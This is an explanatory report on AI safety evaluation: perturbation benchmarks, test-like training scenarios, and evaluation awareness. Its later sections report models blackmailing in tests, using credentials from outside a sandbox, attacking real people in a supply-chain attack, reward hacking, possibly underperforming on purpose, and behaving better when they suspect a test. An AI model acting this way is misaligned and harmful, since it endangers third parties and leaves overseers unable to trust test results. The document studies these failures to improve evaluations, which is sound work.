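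The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated scenarios like those in the tests, keeping only responses in which the model behaved well. Average misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the model's choice, and to about 1% when the researchers used nearly three times as much of this training text. But training on such scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits that covered a wider range of situations.

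A very different dataset, in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked better. Three million tokens of it matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on the audits. The quality of the responses seems to have mattered more than the unfamiliar setting. Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although neither the documents nor the stories resembled the test.

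Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero on this evaluation, compared with up to 96% for Opus 4. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of better behaviour in general, because Anthropic had trained the model on scenarios like the test. A low score can also mean that a model recognised the test.

Kutasov and colleagues also augmented existing training prompts by varying their context. Most of the original prompts contained a harmful request and little else. They left the user's message unchanged but added descriptions of software tools and a wider range of background instructions. The tools were never useful for the request, and none of the tasks required the model to act on its own. Even so, adding these variants to training made misbehaviour on the tests fall slightly faster. Earlier safety training had consisted almost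 entirely of plain chat, so a model could have learned to behave well only when a prompt looked like chat. Putting the same requests in other settings makes the chat format a less reliable cue for when to behave well.

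## What do tests built from generated variants measure?

Tests built from generated variants are useful for finding particular kinds of input that a model mishandles. They are much less useful for estimating how often it will fail in use, because their designers choose which changes to include, how severe to make them and how to score the answers. Three common designs are small tests of one ability at a time, examples that experts edit to change the correct answer, and copies of a standard test with altered wording.

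### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, which borrows from the way software engineers test a program's behaviour without looking at its code. A developer lists the abilities a model needs, such as handling negation, names or typos, and tests each in up to three ways:

- A *minimum-functionality test* is a set of simple examples with known labels. The template "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" gives "I didn't love the food", which is negative.
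- An *invariance test* makes a change that should leave the answer alone, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline.
- A *directional test* makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a message should not make the model rate it as more positive.

Invariance and directional tests can use unlabelled text, because they compare a model's outputs before and after a change to the text. But a model that classifies every message as positive would pass both kinds of test, so a developer also needs tests with labelled examples.

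In 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran CheckList on commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the three services failed 90% to 100% of the time, while RoBERTa failed 7% of the time. RoBERTa scored 91% on an ordinary test of whether two questions mean the same thing, but it failed on every pair like "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" In a user study, practitioners with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

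A failure rate on templates can also reflect the design of the test. BERT failed 95% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", but its training data had only positive and negative labels. The researchers counted an answer as neutral if BERT gave "positive" a probability between one third and two thirds, but its training had not rewarded probabilities in that range.

### Contrast sets

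In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test examples from ten datasets, usually changing the correct answer. In one film review, "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection" became "creates a deep connection". Counterfactually augmented data is made by editing training examples in the same way. The experts made their edits without using a model, so that the tests would not target one model's weaknesses. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes.

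Edited examples might simply be harder, so researchers who had not written the edits also took the tests for four of the datasets. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Dataset | Model, originals | Model, edits | People, originals | People, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (is a statement for or against a claim?) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
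| Quoref (who or what does a passage refer to?) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

People did about as well on the edited film reviews as on the originals, so the model's ten-point drop probably reflects a real weakness. On Quoref, people's scores also fell, by seven points, so some of the model's 15-point drop may come from harder or flawed questions.

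Gardner and colleagues also measured *consistency*, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and all its edits right. For film reviews, BERT's consistency was 77.8%. Combined with its two accuracy scores, this means it got at least one version right in almost every pair. Since the two versions have opposite labels, its usual mistake was to give both the same answer.

Contrast sets can expose failures that ordinary tests would usually miss. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase describes the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. A grammar-analysis program that scored 95.7% on a standard test got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs. Its answers seem to have depended on the verb and noun, regardless of what came after "with". Any one combination of verb, noun and preposition is rare, so an ordinary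 test set would rarely include both versions.

A good score on these tests is weaker evidence than a bad one. Gardner and colleagues point out that experts cannot write every possible edit, so a model may pass a contrast set and still fail on a similar example that the set leaves out.

### Brittlebench

The third design alters the questions in an existing benchmark and compares a model's scores before and after. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied 15 changes in four groups:

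- **Word-level changes:** typos, missing common words such as "the", split or merged words, and extra spaces.
- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text.
- **Added context:** a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrases:** versions by GPT-4o with new vocabulary, new grammar or no restrictions.

They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, three sizes of Qwen 3 and three Llama 3 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are no longer the newest. According to the version of the paper from 23 October 2026, the changes lowered average performance by up to about 21%. (An earlier version gave 12%, a figure that some later work still cites.)

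The table shows six of the eight models. Each drop is the number of percentage points lost under the most harmful change in the group.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
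| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the worst of several, so it overstates the effect of a typical change. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points when random runs of spaces appeared in the text, but only 0.2 when spaces appeared around punctuation marks.

A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Six models form 15 pairs, and the ranking changes if just one pair swaps, which happens easily when two models have nearly equal scores. The 63% is therefore not the chance that any two given models trade places. Romanou and colleagues also report rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order and swapping two neighbours among six models gives 0.94. The average correlation was 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for padding with line breaks, so many of the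 changes went beyond one swap.

### How much of the variation comes from wording?

Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording and how much from some questions being harder than others. Score each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let p_i be the share of wordings under which the model answers question i correctly. The variance of all the scores then splits into two parts:

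$$\text{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\text{Var}_i(p_i)}_{\text{questions}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}_{\text{wording}}.$$

The wording part is zero if the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. *Brittleness* is the wording part divided by the total.

Suppose a model answers four questions correctly under 100%, 100%, 50% and 0% of their wordings. Its average score is 0.625, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. Only the third question's result varies with wording, so the variance due to wording is (0.5 × 0.5)/4 = 0.0625. Brittleness is 0.0625/0.234, or 27%.

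By this measure, wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once, and some answers might have changed even with the same wording.

The score measures the share of total variance that comes from wording, which is easy to confuse with the share of answers that change. Suppose the model in the example improves and always answers the fourth question correctly. Wording affects its answers exactly as before, but the total variance falls to 0.109, so brittleness rises to 57%. A stronger model can therefore look more brittle because it has fewer consistent failures.

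Guessing also raises the brittleness score. If a model knows none of the answers and its choices depend on irrelevant details of the prompt, p is similar for every question and brittleness approaches 100%. Guessing may partly explain why wording accounted for over half of the variance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Romanou and colleagues instead suggest that the models are similarly competent on the benchmark, so they differ mainly in robustness.

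### Do the variants still ask the same question?

Romanou and colleagues checked the four word-level changes most likely to damage a question: typos, missing common words, split words and merged words. GPT-5 judged that 99.8% of 2,400 altered questions kept the information needed to reach the original answer. In the five that failed, the changes damaged critical wording, such as "greater than".

The human judges may have been stricter than GPT-5. Three experts judged a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time. Since GPT-5 rejected almost nothing, most disagreements were probably over questions that the experts rejected. If the 94% refers to the yes-or-no judgement, the share of questions that people would consider sound could be nearer 94% than 99.8%.

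Tran (2026) reports a much lower figure for *perturber*, an IBM tool that applies one of 68 changes to a text. Tran used Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether each changed text kept its meaning. It judged that 100% of texts with formatting or padding changes did, compared with 74% of texts with word-level changes.

Romanou and colleagues ask whether an edited text has the same correct answer, while Tran asks whether it has the same message. An edit can slightly change a text's meaning without changing its correct answer. Conversely, changing American to British spelling normally preserves a message, but it changes the answer to "How many letters are there in 'color'?" For a benchmark with fixed answers, the relevant criterion is whether the correct answer stays the same.

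The texts and changes differ too. Tran's word-level group includes synonyms and confusions such as "there" for "their", and the test used only six seed texts. The 74% is therefore rough evidence that some word-level changes affect meaning, but does not show that a quarter of Brittlebench's questions are faulty.

Brittlebench's check also covers only the multiple-choice benchmarks. On HumanEval, where models complete Python functions, word-level changes cut Qwen 3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. Models often copied these changes into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number". A split word is harmless in most prose, but in code it turns one name into two, so the altered prompt probably no longer sets the same task.

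### Are a language model's paraphrases too easy?

GPT-4o's paraphrases barely affected most of the models, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose by two to three points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust to rewording, or that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by replacing unusual phrasing with standard wording. Models may also do better on text that another model wrote. Sun and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that instructions reworded by people consistently lowered performance.

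The evidence is mixed, because GPT-5 lost 4.6 to 5.7 points on the same paraphrases. Human raters gave nearly all of the paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5 for quality, but a faithful paraphrase can still be tidier than what a hurried user would type. A direct test would compare scores on these paraphrases with scores on the same questions reworded by people.

### Is prompt sensitivity mostly a scoring error?

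Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They put questions from six benchmarks into 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and answer format but not the questions, and scored seven models' answers in two ways.

The conventional method of scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options, without letting it write a full answer. Under this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote an answer and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether it was correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. On mathematics problems,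 where the conventional scoring program could already recognise equivalent answers, both methods gave stable results.

This is strong evidence that poor scoring can make models appear sensitive, but individual answers can still change when the average is stable. Hua and colleagues also had people check 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were consistently right or consistently wrong for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA. On the remaining questions, whether the model was right depended on the template, although gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average. Tran describes the same effect when words such as "their" and "there" are confused. Average accuracy hardly moved, but around fifty answers changed on each model. However, the individual examples Tran presents use the probability-based scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise.

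Their argument applies only partly to Brittlebench, which lets models write freely but counts only an answer placed between two markers. When the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Many of its answers were probably missing or outside the markers.

A separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 excluded questions where the program could not find an answer. In this analysis, three word-level changes lowered the model's score by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 5.1 in the main results. Some of this difference may arise because the analysis gives more weight to larger benchmarks. When Claude reasoned in writing before answering, the drop was 2.4 points, so reasoning helped only slightly.

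A formatting failure may not matter to a person, who can still find the right answer outside the markers, but it may break a program that expects the answer inside them.

Hua and colleagues' evidence for robustness is limited because GPT-4o wrote their templates, which may also be easier than the prompts people write.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

GSM8K is a popular set of school mathematics problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. A program calculated the new answers, so the test checks whether a model's answer changes correctly when the numbers change.

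Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%). Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning. They also suggested that some models had seen the original questions in training.

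*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) disputes Mirzadeh and colleagues' statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact, but a score of 88% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points, roughly the size of Phi-3.5-mini's drop. They acknowledge that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. Most models did score lower on the variants, but they all answered the same 100 originals, so slightly easy numbers in those questions could have raised all their original scores.

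Chance could also explain much of the variation between versions. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores on the 50 sets differed by more than 12 points, which Mirzadeh and colleagues treat as a sign of fragile reasoning. If a model had a 79% chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about four points, compared with three for Gemma's actual scores.

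Another objection is that the new numbers may be harder, since the templates produce more three-digit answers than the original questions do. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that models such as Gemma 2 9B can add and multiply numbers of this size almost perfectly when asked directly. Arithmetic is therefore unlikely to explain a large drop, but small errors could still add up over several steps.

The clearest result comes from questions that include an irrelevant remark. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks cut the accuracy of two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%. These drops are far too large to be sampling error.

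They may still overstate the models' weakness, because some of the remarks seem to be part of the question. One problem asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins", and a reader could reasonably assume the donation matters. Testing people on the same questions, as Gardner and colleagues did, would show how much of the drop comes from ambiguity.

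According to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), people still commonly cite the original GSM-Symbolic paper. The models it tested all date from 2024 or earlier, so its scores are poor evidence about current models.

### Which weights would match real use?

A developer who wants to estimate the harm to ordinary users needs to know how common each change is. If w_k is the share of real prompts with change k, and Δ_k is the accuracy lost when that change is present, the expected loss is

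$$\text{loss}=\sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k.$$

Brittlebench applies every change to every question and does not estimate these weights. perturber deliberately leaves the choice of changes to its users.

The weight given to each type of variant can determine which model looks more robust. In Brittlebench, unrestricted paraphrases lowered GPT-5's score by 4.6 points and Qwen 3 32B's by 0.2, while added quotation marks lowered GPT-5's by 0.8 points and Qwen's by 4.6. If 80% of altered prompts are paraphrases and 20% have extra quotation marks, GPT-5 loses 3.8 points on them and Qwen loses 1.1. With the proportions reversed, GPT-5 loses 1.5 points and Qwen loses 3.8. Equal weighting would be misleading because rewording is surely far more common than five stray quotation marks at each end of a prompt.

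The number of errors in a variant matters as much as how often such variants occur in real use. Brittlebench's default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo. In the essays by native English-speaking students mentioned earlier, 4.7% of words had an error of any kind. If the drop in score is proportional to the number of errors, as Náplava and colleagues roughly found, typos at the students' rate would lower GPT-5's score by about 0.9 points instead of 9.3, and Claude Opus 4.5's by about 0.4 instead of 4.3. NoiseQA's artificial typos exaggerated the harm mainly because they were also more frequent than real errors.

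The simple sum also applies only if each prompt has at most one change. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen 3 8B's score by up to 45 points, far more than either change alone. Real prompts often combine typos, missing punctuation and unusual phrasing, so a developer would also need to measure common combinations.

To estimate the weights, a developer could take a random sample of real prompts, with users' permission, and have people record which departures from standard text occur, how severe they are and which occur together. The results will differ between products, since people dictating to a phone make different errors from programmers pasting in code. They will also differ between groups of users, and an average could hide serious failures for a small group, such as speakers of one dialect, that separate estimates for each group would reveal.

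## What happens when a model can tell a generated test from real use?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would with real users, so a low rate of misbehaviour in the test is weaker evidence that the model is safe. Recent models often recognise tests, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and suppressing it has made some of them misbehave more. Developers can make generated tests more realistic or replay real conversations, but real conversations rarely contain the dangerous situations that safety tests are meant to cover.

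### From a short description to a full scenario

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, shows how developers now generate these tests. According to Anthropic, a researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a plain-language outline of a situation. An "auditor" model plans the scenario and acts it out with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception and sycophancy. One sample seed in Anthropic's technical report tells the auditor to stay in character and try to get the other model to misbehave.

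A small library of seeds produces a lot of text. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 seeds with every model, producing 362 transcripts per model, and three judges scored each transcript. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

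A seed leaves many details open, and the auditor can fill them in implausibly, much as simulated users write unlike real ones. Petri 2.0 distinguishes two sources of cues:

- **The setting:** users who behave implausibly, tools that return inconsistent results, and obvious *honeypots*, which are planted opportunities to misbehave.
- **The task:** unusual authority, access to sensitive information, or contradictory goals.

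Better writing can remove many cues from the setting, but cues from the task often have to stay. For example, a test of whether a model leaks secrets has to give it some secrets.

### When recognition distorts a result

Suppose a model misbehaves at rate a when it believes it is in a test, and at rate b when it believes the situation is real. Let r be the share of tests that it takes for tests, and f the share of real conversations that it wrongly takes for tests. If tests and real conversations are otherwise alike, its rate of misbehaviour is ra + (1 − r)b in tests and fa + (1 − f)b in real use. The tests therefore understate the real rate by

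$$(r-f)(b-a).$$

For example, a model might classify 90% of tests and 10% of real conversations as tests. If it misbehaves in 5% of the cases it classifies as real, and in no others, it will misbehave in 0.5% of tests and 4.5% of real conversations.

Test results are still a fair guide to real use if either bracket is zero. This happens when a model suspects a test equally often in tests and real conversations, say 90% of the time in both (r = f), or when it behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test (b = a). If a model behaves worse when it suspects a test, b − a is negative and the tests overstate the danger.

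### Can models tell the difference?

According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use in 2025. They asked nine models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as one or the other. They scored the models by *AUROC*, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents.

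Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether someone would use the response or only score it. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Because different questions worked best for different models, the researchers used a fifth of the data to choose a set for each model. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did best.

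Asking whether a transcript is a test may make a model more likely to label it a test. If the question raises the scores equally for every transcript, their order stays the same, and so does AUROC. Li and colleagues therefore prefer AUROC to a simple count of "test" answers. They treat their results as an upper limit on how well a model would detect tests unprompted, provided that the model answers honestly.

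Some of this success has little to do with safety scenarios. Many of the test transcripts are short question-and-answer exchanges, which are easy to recognise as exam questions. Chats also make up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of the real ones, so a model that called every chat a test and every agent transcript real would score about 0.60. In a separate experiment on real conversations, the identity of the model that wrote the transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores, and every judge found Claude's transcripts less test-like than those of GPT or Gemini models.

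### Voicing a suspicion

Researchers also count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test, but this can miss most of the cases in which the model could recognise one. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed any awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests less often (72%) but disclosed awareness more often (11%).

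Models differ widely in how often they say they suspect a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports a rate of about 13% for that model. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

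The highest figure comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may sometimes have dismissed the idea, so the figure may overstate how often it believed it was being tested. The figure also does not measure f. If the model raised the same possibility in 96% of real conversations, its suspicion would not distinguish tests from real use.

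These rates come from different tests and count different things, so they do not form a reliable trend. Comparing models from one company is more informative. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

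The same article reports results that are hard to interpret for this reason. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 might have done better partly because it recognised the tests. But Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often and did almost as well, at 3.3%, so recognition probably isn't the whole explanation, unless Opus recognised the tests without saying so.

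Transformer reports that Apollo said that, given GPT-6 Astra's evaluation awareness, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". OpenAI later added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which says that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Acting on a suspicion

To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to alter that recognition while keeping the scenario the same. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using *activation steering*, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it responds. Its researchers had found internal features for ideas such as "fake or suspicious content", which became active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. Suppressing these features made the model voice suspicion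 much less often and, in some cases, misbehave more. Even then, Transformer reports, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition accounts for only part of its improvement.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a reader's summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs that the model was aware of being tested in about 29% of audit scenarios. Suppressing these signs made the model cooperate more with misuse and with harmful background instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even then, the model misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 normally do.

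Neither experiment perfectly isolates evaluation awareness. A feature for "suspicious content" may help a model detect harmful requests as well as fake ones, so suppressing it could increase cooperation with misuse simply because the model no longer detects that a request is suspicious. The pattern in Mythos Preview, where misuse rose but deception mostly did not, also fits this explanation.

Behaviour in the other 71% of scenarios is probably a more reliable signal, as the summary suggests, but those scenarios may also be less tempting, since strong temptation is itself a cue that the scenario is a test. Their average could therefore understate how often the model would misbehave in a serious case.

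Another approach is to edit the model's written reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a discussion published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which covert behaviour increased after researchers removed reasoning where a model had recognised an evaluation. This is more direct evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour than a correlation between voiced suspicion and good behaviour, which could arise because the most obvious tests are also the easiest to pass.

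A model that behaves better when it recognises a test isn't necessarily trying to deceive. Anthropic suspects that recognising the test just makes the model's ethical principles more salient. But the test still overstates how well the model will behave without that cue.

When a model recognizes a test, its score can also misrepresent its ability. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra underperformed on biology tests because it detected that it was being evaluated. This is a guess based on uneven scores, and one outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements.

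### Mistaking real people for a simulation

Mistaking real use for a test can do direct harm. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation to study why. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid.

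But a mistaken belief doesn't fully explain the attacks. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. A developer who dismissed such cases would be relying on the model to judge correctly when the people it affects are real.

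### Making generated scenarios more realistic

Petri 2.0 introduced two remedies. One is a *realism classifier*, a prompted language model that reads each of the auditor's moves before the tested model sees it and requests a rewrite if the move is implausible. Anthropic's researchers also improved the seeds by adding specific names, places and background, removing wording that implied nobody was watching, and moving opportunities to misbehave later in the conversation, where they were less obvious.

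Anthropic tested the classifier and the new seeds on ten models. For Claude models, the median drop in evaluation awareness was 37.2% with the classifier, 21.7% with the new seeds and 47.3% with both. These drops are relative, so a model that had voiced suspicion in 40% of scenarios would still do so in about 21% after a 47.3% drop. The researchers targeted voiced suspicion, and they say they lack concrete evidence about how much silent recognition fell.

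Greater realism also weakened some tests. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, and the transcripts suggested this was because some models missed the honeypots buried among mundane details. A model that never notices an incriminating file has not shown that it would handle one responsibly, so researchers need to check that the model noticed the honeypot before counting its inaction as good behaviour.

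In later work, Anthropic researchers tried a different remedy. They gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real deployments so that it didn't have to invent everything. They measured the *realism win rate*, which is how often a model shown an audit and a transcript of real use picks the audit as the real one. The rate would be 50% if the two were indistinguishable. In tests for *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, the real materials raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

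The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Perhaps recognition has little effect on this behaviour, or perhaps the tests were still too recognisable, since the model usually picked the right transcript even with real materials. The win rate is also a fragile measure, because with two Anthropic models as judges, the same transcript could win or lose depending on its position in the pair. The judges correctly identified a transcript as a test when they saw it alone but became less certain when they saw a second one, so the win rate may make an audit look more realistic than it is.

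### Replaying real conversations

A developer can avoid most artificial cues by starting from real conversations. Li and colleagues describe a technique that Williams, Raymond and Carroll proposed at OpenAI in 2025. A program removes the assistant's last response from a real conversation and has a different model write a new one. Everything the user wrote is real, and the mix of conversations roughly matches actual use, so the method helps make tests representative as well as natural.

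OpenAI has since used this approach, which it calls Deployment Simulation, to look for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5 Thinking through GPT-5.4.

Replayed conversations can still contain traces of the earlier model. When Li and colleagues had a new model rewrite up to the last nine messages, the original model's family explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. The method also works best for checking a single response. If the new model says something different, the user's next real message may no longer make sense, and a simulated user has to take over. Tasks that involve tools are even harder, because the developer has to simulate the tools or risk real consequences.

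Privacy limits who can use such tests. OpenAI removed account details and identifying information, and used only conversations from people who allow their data to improve its models. People who opt out may discuss different matters, so the sample may not be fully representative. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests because OpenAI does not release private conversations. As a substitute, OpenAI tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that rates of undesirable behaviour there predicted the rates in its private data surprisingly well.

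Rare behaviour is a harder problem. If something happens in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n of them is

$$1-(1-p)^n\approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

With 100,000 WildChat conversations, OpenAI has a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. But suppose a dangerous opportunity arises in one conversation in a million, and the model takes it one time in ten. A sample of 1.3 million conversations has a 27% chance of containing no such opportunity, and OpenAI would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the model take one. Some dangers may not appear in past traffic because earlier models lacked the ability or the access to cause them.

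Generated scenarios can give a model as many opportunities to do something dangerous as a researcher wants. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report describes a compromise in which scenarios start from real internal transcripts and run on realistic infrastructure. But if the transcript contains no such opportunity, someone has to add one, and that addition is the part most likely to look planted.
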